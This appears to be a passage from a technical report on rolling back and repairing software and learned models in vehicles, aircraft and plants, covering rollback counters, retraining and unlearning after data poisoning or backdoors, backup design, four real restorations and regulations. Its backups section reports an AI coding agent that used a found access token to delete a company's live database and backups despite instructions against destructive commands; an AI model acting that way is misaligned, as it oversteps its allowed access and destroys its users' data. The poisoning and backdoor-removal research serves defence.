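| 7 | Version 6 with its original description | 6 | Rejects it and reports a possible rollback attack |
| 7 | Version 6 reissued as version 8 | 8 | Installs it |
| 8 | Version 7 again | 7 | Rejects it |
| 8 | Repaired detector, version 9 | 9 | Installs it |

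The file has not changed, so it still has the hash that appears in the original test results. Some devices keep the counter inside the signed file instead. Their makers have to build a new file with a new hash, then show that nothing except the counter differs from version 6.

A maker could avoid the extra signing by giving every release the same counter. Uptane advises against this, because an attacker who took over the Director could then install any old version. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a compromise in which the maker raises a separate security counter only when a release fixes a security flaw. A device running version 7 will accept version 6 again if both have a security counter of 4, but will reject it if version 7 fixed a flaw and has a counter of 5.

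In that last case, reissuing version 6 would be risky, because every car would accept the flawed version as the newest. The maker could add the security fix to version 6, but this would create a new file that needs testing. The maker could also keep version 7's code and restore only version 6's model. If nobody has tested that combination, it is not an approved configuration, even though both parts came from approved releases.

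The counter can also block an automatic return to the earlier version. If the car raises its stored counter as soon as it installs version 7, and version 7 then fails its self-test, the startup program will not load version 6. The car should therefore raise the counter only after the new version has passed the test.

### Retraining without the bad data

A rollback gives engineers time to build a better model. In the earlier example, the wrong 20 mph label entered version 4 of the dataset. The maker can put the model trained on version 3 back into its cars while engineers correct the label and train a replacement.

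The simplest way to train the replacement is to start from the beginning with corrected data. Starting from a checkpoint is quicker, but it only works if the checkpoint was saved before the model was trained on any bad data. Training an image model usually involves many passes through the whole dataset in random order, so every checkpoint after the first pass is affected by every image. If the bad images were introduced in a later stage of training, a clean checkpoint might still exist from before that stage.

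Language models see much of their text only once, so checkpoints can save more work. If bad documents entered 90% of the way through training, developers can restart from a checkpoint saved at 89% and repeat only the last 11%. To resume training properly, they also need to save the training algorithm's internal values, its place in the data and the state of its random number generator.

Retraining removes only the bad data that engineers have found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a model's training data. Even when they identified 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the harmful effects remained. If an attacker planted 1,500 poisoned documents and engineers found 80% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

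Provenance records let engineers take a more cautious approach and remove everything from the same supplier or annotator, including examples that look normal. They lose some good data but are less likely to leave bad examples behind.

### How well does unlearning work?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, do this with an old checkpoint. They train the checkpoint on only the bad data, measure how its weights change, and subtract that change from the finished model:

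$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, θ₁ is the same checkpoint after training on the bad data, and α sets how much to subtract. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the checkpoint and 0.62 after that training. If the weight is 0.90 in the final model and α is 1, the repaired weight is 0.78. The repaired model should keep most of what it learned after the checkpoint, which the developers would lose if they went back to the checkpoint.

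The researchers trained two language models on false information about well-known people and things, then tried to undo the effects. The table shows the share of 1,051 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Without the false information | After training on it | Repaired with a checkpoint from just before | Best result from methods without a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 44.3% | 64.0% | 49.2% |
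| OLMo-2-7B | 49.8% | 37.6% | 47.8% | 40.3% |

For OLMo, a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still raised the score to 45.7%, so a developer who saves checkpoints only occasionally may have a useful one.

Results were less encouraging in another test, where OLMo was trained on facts about 200 fictional authors and the repair was then meant to remove 20 of them. When the repair used a checkpoint from about 100 billion tokens earlier, the model's answers about those 20 were closest to those of a model that had never seen the data only 45% of the time. Its score on the authors it was meant to retain fell from 94% to 83%. With a similar side effect in a sign detector, removing one bad label could make the model worse at recognising other signs.

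Deliberate poisoning is harder still to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave the methods every poisoned example, which a real developer would rarely have, but no method undid all the attacks. They conclude that unlearning currently offers "limited benefit over retraining".

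One of their tests looks for traces that do not affect accuracy. Before training, they add random noise to some images and save a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they calculate a score for each image:

$$I = \frac{\langle g,\,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The vector *ξ* is the saved noise and *ε* is its standard deviation. The gradient *g* shows how changing each pixel of the original image would change the model's error. If the model is no longer affected by the noise, the scores average about zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Over 400 images, the average should then differ from zero by only about 0.05 through chance, so an average of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the noise still affects the model.

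*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that, even when nobody has poisoned the data, unlearned models are more likely than retrained ones to recognise slightly altered versions of examples they were supposed to forget. The paper treats this as a privacy risk, but the finding also means that testing a repaired model only on the exact images it should forget can miss information the model has retained.

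Some unlearning methods work better when engineers know what kind of fault they are looking for. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) repair image classifiers without the original training data. They create a small set of images with the same fault, such as a known backdoor trigger, and train the faulty model further on them to make the fault worse. They then subtract the resulting change in weights from the faulty model's weights. For backdoors, they use the smallest subtraction that reduces the attack's success rate on those images to 1% or less. The method nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

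This method also calculates the change from the finished model instead of from an older checkpoint. When Rezaei and colleagues tried a similar approach on Llama, it raised the score only from 44.3% to 44.5%. The difference may arise because a backdoor has one consistent pattern to subtract, whereas false facts about many subjects do not. The method by Mozafari and colleagues also needs a known trigger, which a developer who has just found strange behaviour may not have identified.

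For a sign detector, retraining is usually better than unlearning. Unlearning produces new weights that need the same checks as a retrained model's, so it saves only training time. For a small image model, that may be a few hours or days. Unlearning is more attractive for very large models, but none of these experiments involved a model for a vehicle or an aircraft.

### Backups the system cannot delete

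None of these repairs is possible if the fault also destroys the stored versions. In a well-documented example from a conventional business system, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Car-rental companies use PocketOS's software for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

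The agent was working in a separate test environment when it found an access token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but a delete command sent directly to its programming interface took effect immediately.

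SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that an agent deleted a database in nine seconds, having guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them, but nothing in the system enforced this. The regular backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so the agent deleted them too.

Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the agent's token could not delete them. SecureWorld reports that staff used these backups to restore the data within about an hour of starting. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent through its programming interface.

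A car maker could lose its archive in the same way if an agent that manages training runs also has permission to delete old models. The program that makes backups needs permission to add files, but not to change or delete them. Deleting a backup should require separate credentials, and preferably a second person. A mirror that copies every change immediately is not enough, because it copies deletions too.

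Uptane recommends keeping every file from the Image repository on a separate offline system, along with its hash and a copy of the database that lists what each vehicle has installed. Administrators can then compare the online files with the offline hashes to find changes an attacker made, and restore missing files.

Backups also have to go back far enough. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If engineers found the wrong sign label after six months, every copy on that schedule would contain it. A maker therefore needs to keep each released model and dataset version for at least as long as any vehicle depending on it is in service, even where the law allows a shorter period.

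### Why makers need to rehearse

PocketOS's data existed throughout, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway at first indicated that it could not recover them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) shows that after another customer lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, a Railway employee had replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A rehearsal could have shown staff which backups survived this kind of deletion and how to restore them.

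NIST's guidance on recovering from cyberattacks calls for a plan before an attack. Route Fifty's *NIST finalizes cyberattack recovery guidance* (2017) reports that the plan should cover who may start the recovery, how people will communicate and where the off-site data is. Even with a written plan, recovery can fail if a password has expired or a file can't be opened.

Small problems add up because a restoration needs many things to work. Suppose there are eight, including the archive, the signing keys, the download servers and the cars' startup programs, and each has a 95% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all eight work is

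$$0.95^8 \approx 66\%$$

Testing each item separately helps, but it can miss problems in how the items work together, such as an old image that the current download server no longer accepts. A full rehearsal could start with a test car running version 7. Staff would retrieve version 6 from the offline archive, sign it as version 8 and install it. They would then check the hash, settings and calibration, and repeat the tests that version 6 originally passed.

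Engineers should also time the restoration. Sending a 2-gigabyte image to a million cars at a combined 100 gigabits per second takes about 44 hours, even if every car is switched on and connected. The maker therefore needs a way to keep cars safe in the meantime, for example by disabling the sign detector.

Retraining needs its own rehearsal, since a stored dataset is of little use if nobody can run the old training code. Engineers can try to rebuild a released model from the archive and compare its behaviour with the original's. Some rehearsals should take place with the company's normal network disconnected, because an attack that makes restoration necessary may also have taken down that network.

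## What have real restorations shown?

Four large restorations show what happens outside rehearsals. In 2025, airlines returned the flight-control computers on thousands of Airbus jets to earlier software. In 2021, Tesla withdrew a driver-assistance update a day after releasing it. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with a faulty data file. In 2019, the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro rebuilt its systems after a ransomware attack.

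Only the Tesla case involved learned models. The other three involved conventional software, but a company restoring a model would face many of the same practical problems, such as finding the affected machines and reaching them.

### The flight that led to the Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French accident investigators (BEA), the autopilot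 corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. BEA thinks the nose probably dropped as control switched between the two computers. JetBlue identified the second computer as the cause, replaced it, ran a test and found no further faults, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Replacing the computer is the right repair for a broken part, but it would not fix a weakness in the software if the new computer ran the same version.

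Airbus reported such a weakness on 28 November. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes a vulnerability to solar flares in the ELAC B computer when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told airlines to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight, and EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day.

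The investigation took 29 days. If the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft each flew nine hours a day, they flew about 1.6 million hours with L104 during that time.

### Reloading some computers and replacing others

The work depended on the computer and the aircraft:

- **Both could handle reloading.** Mechanics loaded L103+ into the first computer, checked its part number, and then did the same with the second.
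- **The computer could accept new software, but the aircraft had no way to load it.** Mechanics replaced both computers with units that already contained L103+.
- **The computer could not accept new software on the aircraft.** Mechanics again had to replace both.

Checking a reloadable computer's part number confirms which version is installed. The number ends in 8 for L104 (3945129118) and in 7 for L103+ (3945129117).

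Airbus estimated that the change would take three hours of labour per aircraft. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA put the labour cost at $255 for each of about 550 US aircraft. At three hours each, all 6,000 aircraft would need 18,000 hours of labour, or roughly ten years' work for one mechanic. Because airlines around the world worked in parallel, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December, according to Airbus (2025).

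Replacing a computer takes longer and requires a spare. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 1,000 aircraft needed a hardware change. Industry sources soon said the real number was smaller, according to Reuters' *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say* (2025).

Even the quick method required mechanics to carry a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connect it by cable, an arrangement meant to keep out cyberattacks. Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reported that at least one major airline did not have enough loaders. If each aircraft took three hours, an airline with four loaders and 60 aircraft would need 45 hours, even with mechanics working around the clock.

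Airlines also had to find out which aircraft needed the work. Industry sources told Reuters that Airbus did not have a fully up-to-date record of the software on each jet, because airlines report changes with a delay. The first alert listed affected configurations but no serial numbers, and engineers spent about 24 hours identifying the individual aircraft.

The disruption varied widely between airlines. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had only four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change. The Colombian airline Avianca had installed L104 on almost 92% of its fleet, and its parent company's chief executive believed that few airlines had been more diligent about upgrading. According to FlightGlobal, Avianca cancelled about 275 flights between 29 November and 2 December and stopped selling tickets for travel up to 8 December. Avianca (2025) announced that it could start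 on its last aircraft only after Airbus had rushed software from France.

An airline that upgraded more slowly would have kept more aircraft flying that weekend, but until then fewer of its aircraft would have had the protections L104 was designed to add.

### What airlines lost by going back

L104 was a safety upgrade. Normally, an A320's computers prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. After some failures the computers switch to a mode called alternate law, in which pilots lose some of these protections. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists what L104 added:

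- a limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back
- continued protection, though less effective, after the loss of both yaw dampers or both flight augmentation computers (which help to stabilise the aircraft)
- a check for abnormally low speed at lift-off
- changes to prevent the loss of both ailerons during take-off

Aircraft that went back to L103+ lost these improvements, which address loss of control in flight. This type of accident accounted for 32% of fatal commercial accidents from 2005 to 2025, more than any other category, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026).

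The reversal was probably still the safer choice. The lost protections mattered mainly after other equipment had failed, whereas the L104 fault appeared in an aircraft cruising normally. But neither Airbus's alert nor the regulators' directives quantified either risk, so an outsider cannot check the comparison.

### Restoring a version before the cause is known

In its first public statement, Airbus (2025) blamed intense solar radiation, which it said could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A particle that hits a memory chip can flip a bit. But researchers at the University of Surrey found this explanation puzzling, because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. A large increase came on 11 November. Normal radiation can also flip bits, so the finding casts more doubt on the radiation being intense than on radiation being the cause.

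It is also not obvious why older software would help, since the particles hit the hardware. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, offers two possible explanations. The newer version may take an action based on a stored condition, and a flipped bit could trigger that action by mistake. Or the computers running L104 may have slightly different hardware.

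The first explanation is plausible because software can be written to tolerate flipped bits. SCSC (2026), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes error detection and correction as the most common defence. For example, a program might store an important value three times and use the value that at least two copies share, so that one flipped bit does no harm. If a later version added a value and stored it only once, a flipped bit in that value could move the elevator. Airbus has not said whether anything like this happened.

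In January 2026, the NTSB described the software design only as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open. Airlines had therefore restored L103+ before investigators had established a cause. They relied on L103+'s earlier approval and on Airbus's finding that the older versions did not have the weakness.

A clean service record is further evidence for a restoration, but it must be very long if the fault is rare. Suppose L104 caused one such event in every 10 million flight hours. L103+ would need about 30 million flight hours without such an event to give 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would take about a year and a half to log those hours.

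### What changed in July 2026

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive on 22 July 2026. It still requires airlines to remove L104 from the affected aircraft, and now identifies the affected computers by part number. Airlines may install a later computer instead of one with L103+ if Airbus has approved it for the aircraft and it is not on the affected list. They can therefore move from L103+ to a repaired successor if Airbus issues one.

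Airlines may not put L104 back on an aircraft after removing it. This ban serves the same purpose as a release counter in a car, but people have to enforce it by checking part numbers.

The directive also gave airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft, following instructions that Airbus first issued in November 2025. Restoring an aircraft's approved configuration includes restoring the right documents, because pilots need a manual that matches the installed software. The software version determines which protections remain after a failure.

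### Tesla's remote rollback

Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta on 23 October 2021 to owners who were testing the system. Drivers had to supervise it. By the next day, drivers were reporting false collision warnings, and some cars had braked for no reason. Tesla stopped the release, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a temporary return to version 10.2. A repaired version, 10.3.1, began to reach cars on 25 October.

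Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covered 11,704 cars. All but 17 had the repaired software by 29 October, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

The report traces the fault to communication between two processors in the car. When the connection failed, the neural networks that analyse video ran less consistently and sometimes gave the wrong speed for other vehicles. The emergency braking system then reacted to a danger that did not exist. Testing the networks separately, on stored images, would probably have missed this, because the problem lay in how the car ran them.

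Tesla turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking in affected cars while it worked on the repair. Like A320 pilots, drivers briefly lost a protection because it had become dangerous.

Tesla could act quickly because it could update the cars remotely and because the fault was obvious to drivers. Few drivers would have complained if the new version had instead missed one in every 500 partly hidden signs. Version 10.2 had just been running in the same cars, but acting quickly left engineers only about two days to write and test 10.3.1, which is too short to find rare faults.

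### CrowdStrike's faulty data file

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of new detection rules that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million devices had crashed, including machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

The file contained no program code and no learned model. CrowdStrike explained in its analysis of the cause that the new rules referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have accessed. The program runs in the core of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer.

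Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had also crashed.

About 99% of the affected program's installations were running again by 29 July, ten days after the crash. If half of the 8.5 million devices each needed 15 minutes of manual work, the repair took about a million person-hours.

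CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program, but that did not help because rule files went to everyone at once. A car maker could make the same mistake with a learned model, since its weights are data, like the rule files. If the maker tests new code on a few cars first but sends new weights to the whole fleet, one bad file can disable every car. Two storage partitions would help only if the startup program returned to the old weights along with the old code.

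### Norsk Hydro's backups

Ransomware called LockerGoga began encrypting Norsk Hydro's files on the night of 18–19 March 2019. The BBC later reported that it had hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Hydro disconnected its plants from the network, switched many operations to manual control, and refused to pay the attackers. Some staff worked from printed orders while specialists restored systems from backups.

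Restoration took weeks in the worst-affected parts of the business, and Hydro postponed its quarterly results from 30 April to 5 June. Manual operation gave the specialists time to check systems before reconnecting them. A plant whose staff no longer knew how to run it without computers would have had to stop or reconnect unchecked systems.

The attackers had entered the network about three months earlier through an infected email attachment. A full server backup made in February could therefore have contained their tools as well as the company's data. In such a case, it is safer to reinstall the operating system and programs from clean originals and restore only the data from the backup. A slow sensor attack can contaminate a vehicle's checkpoints in the same way, although the detection delay there is seconds rather than months.

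### Comparing the four restorations

| | Airbus A320 | Tesla | CrowdStrike | Norsk Hydro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the fault | 29 days from the flight to the alert | About a day | 78 minutes to withdrawal | About three months from the break-in |
| Time to restore most machines | About three days | Less than a week | Up to ten days | Weeks |
| What had been kept | L103+ and some spare computers | Version 10.2 | A working program, once the file was gone | Backups that the attackers had not destroyed |
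| Physical access | Every aircraft | None | Many computers | Many sites |
| Evidence that the restored version was safe | Earlier approval and service, plus Airbus's analysis | Recent use of 10.2; about two days' work on 10.3.1 | The computers had run normally without the file | Checks on rebuilt systems and restored data |

Fast detection did not guarantee a fast recovery. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, yet its customers took longer to recover than the airlines did, because so many computers could no longer receive a fix. Tesla avoided this only because its cars could still download another release after the faulty one. Makers that depend on remote updates therefore need a recovery image that a bad release cannot disable.

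Requiring physical access to load software slows restoration, but it also limits how quickly a fault or an attack can spread. An attacker who took over Airbus's computers could not use them to load new flight-control software into 6,000 aircraft overnight. Because of the same requirement, airlines cancelled flights over a weekend and ran short of data loaders.

The evidence that the restored version was safe came mostly from its past use. Past use is good evidence for flight-control software, since the physics of flight does not change between versions. It is less reliable for a learned model used in driving, because roads change. The training data for a two-year-old sign detector may not include a sign introduced last year, so its maker would need to test the detector again on current data before restoring it.

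None of the four companies had to repair a model that had learned something wrong. Tesla's engineers, for example, could fix the communication between two processors without tracing bad training data. To fix a fault in the weights, a maker would have to find the data responsible, retrain the model and verify the result. So far, the evidence on those steps comes from laboratory experiments.

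## What do the rules for aircraft, road vehicles and industrial plants require?

In all three sectors, binding rules already make companies control which software their products run. For road vehicles, the law also specifically requires companies to deal with failed updates. Rules about the origin of training data are mostly drafts or voluntary standards, although EU law will make some of them binding in 2027 and 2028.

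### How the EU AI Act reaches each sector

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, is a general law that puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. One kind of high-risk system is an AI safety component in a product that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 10** covers data. Developers must document where their training, validation and test data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
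- **Article 12** requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life.
- **Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and security. It lists data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components among the attacks to guard against, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

Few makers of aircraft, cars or machines will apply these articles directly. An annex to the act divides EU product laws into two sections. The articles apply in full to products covered by Section A. Almost none of the act applies to products covered by Section B, and the EU writes similar requirements into each sector's own law. Aviation and motor vehicles have been in Section B from the start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery there too. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational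 safety body Eurogip, concludes that machine makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The European Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For aircraft and road vehicles, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components, and it has no deadline. It could therefore leave out part of Article 10 if it considered that part unsuitable for aircraft.

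Some industrial AI remains fully under the act. The articles will apply directly to AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity from 2 December 2027, and to those in pressure equipment from 2 August 2028. A water company could have to follow all three routes at one site if it used a learned controller for the water supply, a learned safety device on a pressure vessel and a robot arm with a camera.

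Both dates are at least a year later than the EU first planned, a delay it attributes to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A model that only improves a pump's efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people.

A maker that sells one unit of a model before the rules apply can also keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The regulation does not settle whether retraining is such a change, which matters a great deal for learned models.

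### Aircraft: ordinary software rules and a draft for AI

Neither the EU nor the US has a binding aviation rule specifically for learned models. Makers have to meet general airworthiness law, and for software they usually do this by following DO-178C. The FAA and EASA accept this standard as a way to comply, but it is not a law.

DO-178C already covers part of restoration. Developers must protect approved software from unauthorised changes, keep duplicate copies at separate sites, and be able to retrieve the software from an archive. Aircraft that accept new software in the field must be able to detect a corrupted or incomplete load. The standard has no requirements for training data, because conventional software is not trained.

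EU information security rules also require companies to detect security incidents, respond to them and recover. The rules have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026.

EASA and the FAA currently add requirements for learned models one project at a time. EASA writes special conditions based on its concept paper, and the FAA uses issue papers like the one for Collins. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's strategy as starting with standards and the FAA's as starting with applications.

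The two authorities also emphasise different evidence. EASA's data objectives start at the source of the data, while the FAA concentrates on the deployed model. The FAA does expect applicants to set a requirement for how complete their data must be. An applicant could meet that requirement with data of uncertain origin, but would then struggle to show that the labels were right.

A company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep learned models out of aircraft. They suggest that the authorities review some early projects together and use the existing US–EU safety agreement to accept each other's findings.

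EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and presents them as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 10, 12 and 15. The proposed rules set general specifications for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities that its framework covers how developers collect, select and label data, control configurations, and monitor performance in service. It also covers how people override a system and recover from its errors.

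These specifications are not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to write the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not done so by September. Applicants need the second proposal as much as the first, because it will determine which approvals depend on the specifications.

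The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, is also unfinished. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The worked examples and supporting information are due six months later.

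The August 2025 draft covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C. EUROCAE's current listing gives no sign of a wider scope. The draft also leaves out information security, which the committee is studying separately, so it will do little to help developers guard against poisoned data.

EASA wants to use the standard to support its own rules, so the timing of its publication matters to the agency. Each authority will still have to accept the published standard formally, as it did with DO-178C.

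### Road vehicles: approved updates and a duty to recover

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156, on software updates, have shaped vehicle software since 2021. They apply in countries that have joined a 1958 treaty on vehicle approval, including EU members, the UK and Japan, but not the US or China. In the EU they became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains.

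Under Regulation 155, makers must manage security risks from their suppliers, watch for attacks on vehicles in use and respond to them. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), they need an audited system for managing updates. For each update, they must record which vehicles it is for and what software those vehicles have before and after it. They must also check that the update is compatible with each vehicle's configuration and protect the update against tampering. Neither regulation covers the origin of training data, but the voluntary ISO/PAS 8800 does.

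Regulation 156 also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System (SUMS)* explains that the maker defines the number and that an inspector can read it from the vehicle. Suppose a car's steering software has the number S-12. The maker keeps a register of the program versions that belong to S-12 and data for checking them, such as hashes. The inspector can then compare the car's software with what the authority approved.

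The number alone is weak evidence about a learned model because it is a label, so the inspector still has to check the files against the register. Under the original text, a maker changes the number only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. A maker could therefore retrain a model and keep the same number if it judged that the approval was unaffected.

Governments are still revising these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, describes amendments to how makers use the software identification number. The UN vehicle forum put these amendments forward for a vote in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a May 2026 proposal that would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering. Makers could then apply for separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

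If an update fails or stops partway, the maker must ensure that the vehicle can either return to the previous software version or reach a safe state. Summaries often mention only one of these options. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, lists restoring the previous version, while itemis mentions the safe state. A car with two storage partitions can meet the requirement by restarting from the one that holds the previous version, and a car with a single partition could meet it by staying immobile until a garage reloads its software.

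This duty covers updates that do not install properly, but not a faulty version that installs correctly. Tesla's version 10.3 installed and ran before cars began braking for no reason, so a rule like this would not have required the company to have version 10.2 ready. Recall law covers such defects, but it lets the maker choose whether to remedy them with an old version or a new one.

### New UN rules on automated driving

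In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. Makers would need an audited safety management system covering the automated driving system's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They would also have to show that their simulations are credible, test on tracks and public roads, and report on performance after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

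The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for the countries in the 1958 treaty, which accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the US and China, where it takes effect only through national law. It requires makers to document a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation 185 is still a draft, although UN News reported that the new framework would enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified treaty members of the draft on 30 July. It will become a regulation after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object.

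Vehicles will also need a data recorder for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an April 2026 correction to the draft requires the recorder to save images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a crash, to seven seconds after it. At the uncompressed rate given earlier, those 14 seconds would take up about 2.6 gigabytes per camera. The images could show investigators that a branch was hiding a sign, but investigators would also need the exact version of the model to find out why it misread the sign.

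### Rules about national origin

China has its own compulsory standards, which took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. GB 44495 covers cybersecurity, GB 44496 covers software updates in much the same way as Regulation 156, and GB 44497 covers data recorders for automated driving. In May 2026, China told the UN forum that it wanted an international rule on vehicle data security. China offered to base the work on its own standards and propose detailed requirements by February 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

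Since 2021, China has also required companies to store important vehicle data inside the country, including video of a vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and to get a security assessment before exporting it. A foreign manufacturer may therefore have to work in China to train or fine-tune a model for Chinese roads.

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale, and NHTSA can order recalls. However, a January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars cars whose software for automated driving or external communications comes from companies with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030.

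The rule excludes software from banned suppliers, however good its training data is. A model from an approved supplier may still have poor data. Before returning to an older version, makers also need to check who supplied that version's components.

### Industrial plants: version logs, backups and nuclear safety

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets requirements for safety software whether or not the software includes a learned model:

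- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely, and make this information easy to get at any time.
- It must collect evidence of any change to that software, whether authorised or not.
- It must keep a log of the safety software versions loaded after sale for five years after each upload.

Stricter rules apply to machines with what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour. These machines must record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. It must also be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe. The phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one that stops learning before it enters service.

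The regulation has only brief requirements on data origin. For autonomous machines and other machines that rely on sensors for safety, the maker's technical documents must, where appropriate, describe the data and the development, testing and validation processes. The AI requirements due by August 2028 should add the detail in Article 10.

Industrial controllers will also come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to produce a software bill of materials, supply security updates and let users reset a product to its original state. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's security requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Cars and certified aircraft equipment are exempt because they have their own rules.

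IEC 62443 has the most direct requirements for restoration. A control system must be able to make backups without disturbing the plant, and to return to a known secure state after a disruption. At higher security levels, operators must also be able to automate backups and verify that they work. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or national law requires it. Its backup requirement covers system information in general, so operators have to remember to include model weights along with controller programs.

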